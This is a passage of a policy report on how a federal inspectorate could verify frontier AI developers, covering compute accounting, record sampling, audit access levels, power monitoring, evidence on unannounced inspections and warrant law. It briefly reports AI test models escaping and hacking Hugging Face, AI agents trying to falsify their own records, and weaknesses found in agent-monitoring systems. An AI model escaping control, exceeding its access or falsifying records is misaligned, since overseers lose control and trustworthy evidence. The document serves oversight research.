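The utilization figure is the weak point. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and how much depends on the model, the network and the skill of the engineers. The same cluster would perform 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. The difference, about 1.6 × 10^26, is larger than the 10^26 FLOP at which some laws, and ARI's blueprint, begin to treat a model as a frontier model.

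Suppose a company declares one run of 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and says it achieved only 30% utilization. If it actually achieved 50%, the cluster could also have trained an undeclared model above the threshold. The totals look plausible either way, and inspectors can't easily calculate what utilization the company should have achieved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this calculation among the open research problems.

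Totals show the most computation the declared chips could have done. Even at 100% utilization, these chips could not have performed more than 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a company that reports a larger run must have had chips it did not declare. Totals can also expose a crude falsehood, such as a claim that a cluster was idle in a month when it drew full power. But they cannot rule out an undeclared run. For that, inspectors need logs showing which chips each job used, for how long and at what utilization.

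### Sampling the job records

Inspectors will not have time to check every job, so they need to know how many to check. For a random sample, a good approximation is:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the total number of records, d is the number of false ones, and n is the number inspectors have to check. The inspectors choose β, the chance they will accept of missing every false record. If they check a share n/N of the records, any particular false record has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

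If 20 of 1,000 records are false and inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing them all, they must check a random sample of about 140 records, since 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) ≈ 139. They would need to check about 450 if only five records were false, and 950 if only one was. Sampling is therefore more efficient for detecting widespread falsification than for finding a single false record. Inspectors would probably check all of the largest jobs and sample from the rest.

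Inspectors won't know d in advance, so they have to decide how many false records would be enough to matter. The calculation also assumes that they pick the records themselves, at random, and that they will recognize a false one. They can't do that just by reading the record, so they might compare it with the code that the job ran, the files it produced and the cloud provider's own log, or ask the engineer who started the job.

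Inspectors cannot find a job that the company left off its list by sampling the list. To find missing jobs, they can pick a chip and an hour at random and ask the company to show what the chip was doing. In the example above, an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 3% of the cluster's working time, if it ran as efficiently as everything else. About 90 random picks would give a 95% chance of landing on it at least once. The company would then have to admit to the run or invent another job to explain that hour, with code, output files and an engineer who claims to remember the job.

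### Following one model and questioning the staff

Inspectors would need to compare a company's records with each other, because checking each one separately does not show whether they are consistent. They would choose one model and follow it from its training data to its use inside the company, looking for the list of datasets, the jobs that trained the model, the versions saved during training, the test results and the decision to let staff use it. The access logs would show who used it and when. The company would need to explain any missing stage. For instance, a model with no training job in the logs may have been trained on a cluster that the company did not declare.

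Inspectors should also start from the access logs and check the models they find there against the company's list, because the logs may show a model that the list omits. Such a model can be important even if the company never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

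Staff interviews help because a large training run involves many people. The engineer who runs the cluster, the manager who pays the cloud bills and the researcher who plans experiments all know from their own work roughly how many big runs took place this year. Inspectors would ask them separately and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues consider interviews a relatively simple method with ample precedent, but are unsure how well it works because that depends on how well people can lie. A false story is harder to maintain when more people have to tell it, so interviews are much weaker if only three researchers know about a project.

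### Testing the model and settling discrepancies

Logs can show how a company trained a model, but inspectors have to test the model to learn what it can do. They might repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether they get similar results, and add tests the company has not seen. Before they start, they need to confirm they have the right model, since a company could hand over a weaker version by mistake or on purpose.

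Outside investigators do not always get access to the right model. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside team could not query the main model involved. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team was also limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR says its report notes any important redactions. Official inspectors would need a legal right to test any model they find in the logs.

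Inspectors can also test the safeguards around a model. Charnock and colleagues mention that METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company could truthfully declare that it has such monitoring and still give a misleading impression of how well it works.

By this stage, the inspectors will have a list of discrepancies, most of which probably have ordinary explanations. For example, someone may have restarted a crashed job under another name, or two systems may have recorded the time in different time zones. The company should have a chance to explain each discrepancy, but inspectors should check the explanation against a record that the team giving it did not produce. A large unexplained discrepancy would be a good reason for a for-cause inspection.

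A company may also refuse to show inspectors something. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by more than 40 researchers, recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences from a refusal without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Shavit goes further and treats refusal to comply with the checks as an indication of guilt. The first approach seems better suited to domestic inspections, where a company can have a legitimate reason to withhold something.

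### How much access do inspectors need?

Researchers have mostly discussed access to the model itself. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and see its outputs, much as a customer can. White-box access adds the weights and the internal calculations that produce each answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) takes a compatible position, defending black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that such access shows how the system really behaves and avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

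Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors by training small neural networks to carry out an audit task. They varied how much of the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing deeper into the model when the task was to measure how differently a model treats two groups of people. Seeing the internals was decisive for noticing that a developer had reported the model's answer to a different question. For detecting lies by language models, the first level of access to the internals was crucial, but seeing still more did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not encountered in training.

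So an inspectorate can only sometimes make up for limited access with more testing. It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier developers, because two of the three tasks used very small models and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters. The experiment also did not cover logs and documents.

Records such as scheduler logs and cloud invoices matter most for checking a company's roadmap. Inspectors need them to find out whether the company ran an undeclared training job, which the weights reveal little about. White-box access, which includes the weights, is important for checking whether a model is deceptive or whether the company has tampered with its answers. A law could therefore let inspectors routinely examine records, speak to staff and query any internal model, but give them the weights only in cases that require them.

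Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that combine access to models with access to companies. Higher levels require deeper access and more time, and justify more confidence in the result.

| Level | Typical access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed runs; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
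| AAL-2 | Months; partial view of model internals; samples of logs; compute records; interviews | Sloppy safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed runs; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
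| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections | Even fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper very loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer.

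A roadmap inspection could catch undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3 or above, and only with adequate compute accounting. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult to reach, and their early-2027 date for it depended on significant investment starting soon. Part of the difficulty for the private auditors they had in mind is getting the authority to examine any system and interview anyone relevant. Congress could grant a federal inspectorate that authority, but it could not create reliable compute accounting by passing a law. Without that accounting, even inspectors with full legal powers might be working at something closer to AAL-2.

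### Evidence from outside the company's records

All the checks described so far rely at least partly on logs the company keeps. Researchers are increasingly looking for evidence that would be harder for the company to falsify. Much of this work is meant for international treaties, where one government has to verify what another is doing, so its standard of proof is higher than a US regulator would usually need.

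In an early and influential 2023 proposal, Shavit suggested that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, along with the snapshot's digital fingerprint. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether their snapshots matched the declared runs. Larger runs would require checking fewer chips. For a company with 100,000 chips, checking about 60 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. A run of 10^25 FLOP would require checking about 770 a year, and one the size of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 about 24,000. The scheme needs special firmware on the chips. It also needs a reliable way to detect falsified training records, which Shavit left as an open problem.

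Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to verify both that a developer has described its declared uses of compute accurately and that it has no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centers. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, one intercepting the data that chips exchange and the other measuring physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

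The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they work. The technical layers might eventually give stronger evidence, though Baker and colleagues expect that a determined company or state could get around them until research has advanced substantially. A US inspectorate that begins work in the next year or two would therefore have to rely substantially on interviews and whistleblowers. Hidden data centers are also less of a worry in the United States, where officials could ask chip sellers, cloud companies and electric utilities for their records.

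An agency could attach a power meter to an existing building and protect it from tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers coarse power monitoring feasible today, but warns that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, are more optimistic. Their method detects a regular rhythm in the building's power use, which occurs because the chips in large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. It detected nearly all training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, and hiding them took considerable resources. However, the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

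Other researchers measure closer to the chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current that a chip draws with a recording of the declared work. The check works only if that recording is genuine, so inspectors would have to supervise how it is made. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the company used it. The method does not cover computers that the company has not declared. An agency could sensibly test several of these tools with a cooperative developer before relying on any of them to accuse a company.

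### What compute records miss

Inspectors with perfect compute records would still learn only how much computing took place and its declared purpose. A better training method can produce the same capabilities with less compute. For this reason, ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to review the 10^26 FLOP threshold on a fixed cycle, and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do. Until then, a company that found a much more efficient method could train a very capable model below the threshold without having to report the run.

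Inspectors would also struggle to detect small experiments. A dozen researchers might test a new training method on a few hundred chips for a week, and the result could matter more to the company's next model than another month on the main cluster. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and Shavit's system does not apply to small-scale training. In the example of 100,000 chips, 300 chips working for a week would use about 0.02% of the quarter's capacity, which is too little to show up in a compute balance, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

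Inspectors would do better to look at what a company does after a small experiment succeeds. Somebody usually writes up the result, and managers move people and chips to the new idea. Research memos, planning documents and interviews could show this months before a large training run begins. These sources also contain some of the company's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would need to be able to ask how a discovery affects the company's plans without always demanding to know how it works.

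The automation of research is even harder to judge from compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests several measures companies could track, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labor, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Many of these figures exist only inside the company, and an inspector could audit some of them much like any other business record.

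But an accurate figure is not enough for the agency to decide how to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Chan and colleagues give no clear threshold at which automation becomes excessive. A developer might report that AI agents working on their own use 40% of its research compute, and inspectors might confirm the number to within a percentage point. Unless Congress or the agency had set a limit, the company would have broken no rule, even if the inspectors found the figure worrying.

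## Do inspections without notice find more than announced ones?

An inspection without notice helps catch a violation only if the company could have hidden or corrected it during a notice period and inspectors can see it when they arrive. A restaurant can wipe down a dirty counter in ten minutes, but it can't replace a broken refrigerator that fast. Inspectors who never open the refrigerator will miss what is inside whether or not they called ahead.

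The company also needs a reason to prepare. If nothing happens to companies that fail an inspection, many won't bother to clean up beforehand, and announced visits will find much the same problems as unannounced ones.

### Restaurants

The clearest measurement of the effect of surprise comes from Las Vegas, where casinos, hotels and malls often house several restaurants. Health inspectors arrive without notice and may inspect several of them in one visit. The first restaurant has almost no warning, but the others have probably heard that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare the same restaurants' results when they were inspected first and when they were inspected later.

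Restaurants received 21% more demerits when they were the first inspected in a building than when they were inspected later. They also received 31% more citations for critical violations, which relate directly to foodborne illness or injury. The warning that made this difference averaged only about 84 minutes, measured from the inspector's arrival in the building to the start of the later restaurant's inspection.

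The difference was mostly in problems that staff could fix quickly. Surprise inspections found 26% more procedural lapses, such as failing to wash hands, but only about 5% more problems that nobody could fix the same day, such as bad plumbing or pests. Makofske also tested whether inspectors getting tired or visiting the dirtiest kitchens first could explain the results, and found that they probably did not.

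*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles restaurants, found smaller effects. Surprise inspections detected about 8% more violations and 16% more of the most severe ones. The data did not show which restaurant in a building was inspected first, so the study probably understates the effect.

The choice of inspector can matter too. Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. The difference is unadjusted, but they found two likely reasons for it. Restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about, and inspectors pay more attention on their first visit. An agency that sent the same two people to an AI developer every time might lose some of the benefit of surprise, although those inspectors would understand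 the company's systems better.

### Hospitals

The only large randomized trial to directly compare unannounced and announced inspections found no significant difference. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 hospitals were given a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected the inspection in the two days before it. A nurse and a doctor inspected the hospitals in the unannounced group about three months earlier than expected.

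The inspectors made 16,202 measurements against 113 indicators of quality and safety. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of measurements with notice and 96.0% without. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving no notice ran from 2.5 percentage points lower compliance to 1.3 points higher. Compliance with six standards critical to patient safety did not differ significantly either.

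The trial is good evidence that unannounced inspections did not expose widespread hidden failures in Danish hospitals. It is weaker evidence that surprise has no effect, because the hospitals did so well that inspectors had few problems to find. The failure rate with notice was only 3.5%, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points would have increased it by about 70%. The trial therefore can't rule out a relative increase as large as the one in Las Vegas.

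The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the results would not become public or affect their accreditation. Managers already complained about the burden of inspections, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some in the announced group may have decided to do nothing, though they found no proof of this. An AI developer facing a large fine or a blocked release would have much more to gain from preparing.

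Hospitals seem to change their behavior when inspectors are present. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 US hospitals during the week of an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93% in inspection weeks.

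Hospital infections and the study's other safety measures did not change significantly. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, a report from Harvard Medical School, the researchers thought clinicians might have been more careful because somebody was watching. The study did not compare unannounced inspections with announced ones, so it does not measure the value of surprise. But it suggests that even unannounced inspectors may see better work than usual, because the staff know they are there. Inspectors would need records from earlier weeks to see how staff normally work.

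Australia made short-notice assessments mandatory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, a 2026 study protocol. The protocol notes that the Danish trial did not examine whether unannounced visits improve a hospital's safety culture. If hospitals stay ready all year because an inspector might come at any time, unannounced visits could eventually find fewer problems even when they are working as intended.

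### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always inspects American drug factories without notice, but for years it warned foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Drug Safety* (2022). In January 2014, the FDA cut the notice period in India to one business day or less.

Eban (2019), a journalist who spent a decade investigating generic drugs, describes the first unannounced visit, to a factory owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. The FDA had planned it for a Monday but feared a leak, so two investigators went on Sunday morning. They found dozens of workers preparing for Monday by backdating records of training, cleaning and laboratory tests. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. Another factory had perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

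According to Eban, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60% under the program. This was not a controlled comparison, since the agency may have visited worse factories or inspected them more closely. The Ranbaxy visit is better evidence of how surprise works, because one more day would have given the workers time to finish.

The FDA ended the program in August 2015. GAO reports that the agency lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating it, and wanted to analyze the data it had collected. So after more than a year and a half of short-notice inspections, the FDA did not know how much the short notice had affected the results.

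The FDA began a more careful pilot in India and China in March 2022, with plans for about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections. "Unannounced" visits can come with up to 72 hours' notice, although some factories get less than an hour. The announced group gets at least eight weeks. GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections by May of that year, 94 of them in India. Visa procedures and new national security laws had slowed the work in China, and officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years.

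The FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. On May 6, 2025, it announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories anyway. It also noted that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had time to prepare. The comparison suggests that foreign factories need more attention, but it can't show how many problems companies concealed because they had notice.

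RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that an FDA official has since said the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in the two countries in fiscal 2026 than the year before. But a no-notice policy does little at factories that aren't inspected, and foreign food inspections, which the 2025 announcement also covered, fell that year to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. Waldman and Roberts (2025) report in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* that current and former officials blamed staff cuts for the drop.

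An AI inspectorate could learn from the first Indian program by deciding at random, from the start, which visits to announce. But with only a handful of companies to inspect, it would need years to collect enough visits for a clear answer. It could get more data by varying the notice by site or type of check instead of by company.

### More inspections or better-aimed ones

Inspections can improve safety even if surprise adds nothing. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that regulators had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no discernible effect on jobs, wages,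 sales or the companies' survival.

The random selection makes this strong evidence that safety inspections work. But the study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so it can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the visit. It also had an unusually simple measure of success, because workplaces have injuries every year that regulators can count. An AI inspectorate would mainly be trying to prevent rare disasters, so it would have to judge itself by something else, such as the number of false statements it found.

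Extra inspections do not always help much. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants in a sample of 960, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the plants with extra inspections increased their compliance only slightly.

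The likely reason is that the regulator was already visiting the plants it most suspected. It inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have, even though it had poor information on how much each plant polluted.

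An AI agency could easily decide which companies to visit, since there are so few, but it would be harder to decide what to look at inside them. A whistleblower's report, an unexplained gap in the compute records or a sudden jump in the number of staff using an unreleased model would be a better reason for a visit than random selection. Some random visits would still be useful, because a company that knew what attracted inspectors could avoid showing those signs.

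Makofske also warns that if an agency sends more inspectors to companies with bad results, it may end up targeting those worst at anticipating visits. A company that cleans up in time looks safe and gets fewer visits. A developer with a large legal team and good contacts in Washington could benefit from this.

### Laws against advance notice

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes it a crime for anyone to give advance notice of a workplace inspection without authorization, and the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 does the same for mines. Offenders can be fined or jailed. The bans can apply to a company's security guard as well as to a government employee.

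The mine law allows almost no advance notice of safety inspections. The workplace rules let officials give notice if workers are in imminent danger, if the inspection needs special preparation, or if they have to make sure the right people are present. An AI law might need similar exceptions, since a data center can be hard to inspect without the engineer who runs it.

A ban on notice can't make an inspection a complete surprise. Inspectors have to get past a front desk, and the Las Vegas restaurants needed only an hour or so to improve their results. Information can also leak before the visit. In India, hotel staff passed on FDA investigators' itineraries, and staff in the FDA's own India office had tipped off the industry. In the United States, employees of the audit regulator leaked lists of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG. An AI law would therefore need to cover cloud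 providers, data center landlords and government staff, all of whom might learn of a visit before the developer does. An agency can usually get a warrant without telling the company.

### When detection is not enough

Inspections deter violations if the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain. Makofske describes the expected penalty as the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors come and find the violation. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

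Suppose an agency visits a developer on four random days a year, and each visit has a 50% chance of finding a violation that lasts all year. The chance that all four visits miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%, so the agency will catch it about 94% of the time. If notice let the company hide the violation well enough to cut each visit's chance to 20%, the agency would catch it about 59% of the time.

Suppose the violation is worth $500 million, perhaps because it lets the company release a model months before its competitors. A fine of $1 million a day for a full year comes to $365 million. With a 94% chance of detection, the expected fine is about $342 million, so a company that cares only about money would still break the rule. More inspections could not change this, because the fine would be only $365 million even if detection were certain.

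The fine would have to be about $1.5 million a day to exceed the gain. A penalty that grows with the size of the company could also work. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, or about $560 million after allowing for the chance that the company escapes detection. Or the agency could take away the gain by delaying the release or ordering the company to stop using the model.

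The 94% figure assumes that each visit is an independent chance to find the violation. If the company has hidden it so well that inspectors who miss it once will always miss it, three more visits add little. It also assumes that the violation lasts all year. If a violation lasts L days and leaves no trace, the chance of catching it is:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × L/365)^4

This gives a 41% chance of catching a violation that lasts 90 days, but only a 7% chance for one that lasts two weeks. An agency could raise the chance by visiting more often, but it would need a great many visits to catch short violations reliably. It would do better to make sure that short violations are recorded in a reliable log, so that any later visit can still find them.

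### What surprise could show at an AI developer

None of these studies involved an AI company, so we can't apply their effect sizes to AI developers. The pattern in Las Vegas probably does apply, so surprise should help most with things a developer can change quickly and least with things that take weeks to change.

Digital records are the quickest to change. Ranbaxy needed dozens of workers and a weekend to backdate its forms, but one employee with the right permissions could delete a month of access logs in a few minutes. An AI agent might also tamper with records, since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own in the Hugging Face incident. Even an hour's notice is too long to protect digital records, and inspectors who arrive unannounced may still lose some while they wait in the lobby.

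A tamper-evident log offers better protection. In a common design, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch unless the company also rewrites every later entry. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to the agency once a day, a rewritten log won't match the fingerprints the agency holds. Inspectors could then announce their visit and still verify that the entries covered by the last fingerprint had not changed since the agency received it.

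Such a log shows only that nobody changed an entry after it was made. An employee can still enter a false description of a training job on the day it starts, and the company can run a job on a cluster that isn't connected to the log. An inspection without notice could help with both problems, because inspectors might find the job running and ask the engineers about it before they have agreed on an answer.

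Large training runs are hard to hide at short notice. A ten-week run will not be over three days after a phone call announcing an inspection. The company could pause it, but it would still have the saved versions of the model, and the cloud provider and electric utility would have their own records. A few days' notice should therefore do little harm to a check for large training runs. Eight weeks' notice, as in the FDA's announced inspections, could give the company time to finish the run and move the model elsewhere.

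Surprise visits might be most useful for checking how a company uses its models internally and whether staff follow its safety rules. Before an announced visit, a manager could cut off most employees' access to an unreleased model, turn on monitoring that had been off for months, or remind staff to read what an AI agent proposes before they approve it. All of this takes less than a day. A good log would record some of these changes, but a logged approval does not show whether the person who gave it understood what they were approving.

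Inspectors could sit with the reviewers who approve agents' actions and watch them work. The hospital study suggests that reviewers would be more careful than usual while being watched, so inspectors should compare what they see with the previous month's records. If, hypothetically, reviewers averaged 8 seconds per approval last month and take two minutes during the inspection, the 8-second figure is probably closer to normal practice.

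When inspectors arrive at the headquarters of a developer with several sites, staff at its data centers know within minutes and can change records or access rights remotely. Restaurant inspectors face a similar problem at a casino with several restaurants, and Makofske suggests sending teams to inspect several restaurants in a building at once. An AI agency could likewise send teams to the headquarters and the main data center at the same hour, and ask the cloud provider to preserve its records at that moment.

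### The costs of arriving without warning

Surprise visits waste some of the inspectors' time. In the first phase of the FDA's current pilot in India, investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and another whose staff said they were not ready for an inspection. In two other cases, a foreign regulator was already there. The FDA also decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, although most had previously gone alone. It still announces some inspections in the United States so that the right records and staff will be available.

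Unannounced inspections may disrupt a company less than it fears. The Danish inspectors reported no more inconvenience from unannounced visits than from announced ones, and hospital staff responded well to the unannounced visits. But an inspector's mistake could be expensive for an AI developer. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping a training run on 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million in idle chips alone. Inspectors can read a run's logs and monitoring data while it continues, so a law could let them stop it only in an emergency.

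Hurried access to secure systems is a more serious worry. An employee who has to create accounts for two strangers within an hour might give them more access than they need or forget to close the accounts afterward. A spy could also pose as an inspector to steal the weights of an unreleased model, which would be valuable. A company that had never prepared for such a visit would have a fair reason to make inspectors wait, but a dishonest company could use the same reason to stall.

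The agency and the company could agree on most of this in advance, including which inspectors may come, how the company will confirm their identity, which read-only accounts they will use and where they will work. The accounts would stay inactive until the visit. The company would know how an inspection works but not when the next one will happen.

The first visit could also be short. Since April 2026, the FDA has been testing one-day assessments, partly to reduce disruption at lower-risk sites, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA: Pilot Program for One-Day Inspectional Assessments*. An AI agency could use one unannounced day to secure the logs, see who is using which models and speak to a few employees separately. It could then schedule the slower work, such as reconciling compute and testing models, for a date when the company's engineers can help.

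## Could federal inspectors enter an AI company without a warrant?

Federal inspectors would probably need a warrant if an AI developer refused to let them in. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Congress could try to exempt inspections of AI developers from the warrant requirement, as it did for mines, but courts might well strike the exemption down. The agency would lose little by getting warrants, because a judge can issue them without telling the company.

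### The rule for business premises

Roland Camara, a San Francisco tenant, refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant, and the city brought a criminal complaint against him. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), reasoning that without a warrant, an occupant can't know whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go or whether the inspector has proper authority. In the companion case, *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the same rule to a fire inspection of a warehouse.

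The Court also made these administrative warrants much easier to get than criminal ones. An agency only has to show that it has reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect and that the building meets them. A standard based only on the time since the last inspection can be enough. The agency does not need evidence of a violation at that address. In an emergency, officials may not need a warrant at all.

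The Supreme Court soon began to make exceptions to the warrant requirement, which a federal appeals court reviewed in *Johnson v. Smith* (10th Cir. 2024), a case about a Kansas bird-dog kennel. In 1970, the Supreme Court accepted warrantless inspections of liquor businesses, which Congress had first authorized in 1791. Two years later, it accepted them for gun dealers, because inspectors had to come often and unannounced to keep track of weapons.

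In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court refused to extend the exception to ordinary workplaces. A safety inspector had tried to inspect an electrical and plumbing business without a warrant or any complaint about it. The government argued that employers would fix or hide violations while inspectors got a warrant. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte* (without hearing from the company) and that inspectors can then arrive without notice. It also objected that the law let officials in the field decide almost freely whom to search and when.

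*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) upheld warrantless inspections of mines. Federal law required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, and it set out the standards mines had to meet. A quarry operator objected that the federal government had regulated quarries only since 1966. The Court replied that a long history of regulation can't be essential, because then the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant.

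The current test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police without a warrant found stolen vehicles and parts in a junkyard. The business must first belong to a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy because they know the government will inspect them. A warrantless inspection is then reasonable on three conditions:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
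- The regulation would not work without warrantless inspections.
- The rules on when and how inspections happen are regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

The Court read the exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and a hotel operator who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court held, five to four, that hotels must first have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. It also rejected the city's claim that hotels were closely regulated, noting that the Court had placed only four industries in that category in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards.

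### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

The Tenth Circuit drew four factors from these cases: the industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensive and intrusive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten the public if unregulated.

AI developers have a good argument on the first three. Federal officials have no history of inspecting them. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, but their laws rely on published frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, private audits. In *Burger*, the Supreme Court pointed to 38 other states with laws like New York's. Kansas had been inspecting training kennels for 33 years, and nine states had comparable inspections, but the Tenth Circuit found this too little to call kennels closely regulated. It sent the case back so that Kansas could offer more evidence.

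The government's best argument is that frontier AI is dangerous. The nuclear power example in *Dewey* fits it well, since the industry is young and some of its products could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers could answer that a general-purpose model is more like a hotel. The Court accepted in *Patel* that criminals use hotels, but said the same was true of almost any business and that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous. That answer is less convincing after the escapes of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face with no customer involved. But the mining industry in *Dewey* had a long record of deaths, and AI developers have no comparable record.

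Courts also disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to fall under the exception. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. Many of the leading AI companies are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court has applied the exception to massage businesses, so it may be more open to new categories than *Patel* suggests.

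The government would have a stronger case for warrantless inspections if the law defined the industry narrowly. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter fishing boats as part of the closely regulated fishing industry because the two businesses were too different. Makers of harmless software could raise the same objection to a law covering everyone who builds AI. A law limited to companies above high thresholds for compute and revenue would cover only a few firms, and Congress could present evidence that their work is dangerous. In *Dewey*, the Court gave weight to this kind of judgment by Congress.

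Developers would probably fight the warrant exception in court. Google filed a brief in *Patel* arguing that the exception did not apply to hotels, and the Court cited it when warning that a loose test could cover almost any business. A company could also challenge the whole statute rather than a single inspection, which *Patel* confirmed is possible. The motel owners in that case sued in 2003 and won in 2015, so an AI inspectorate that relied on warrantless entry could operate for its first decade without knowing whether its main power was legal.

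### Can a new law create the exception?

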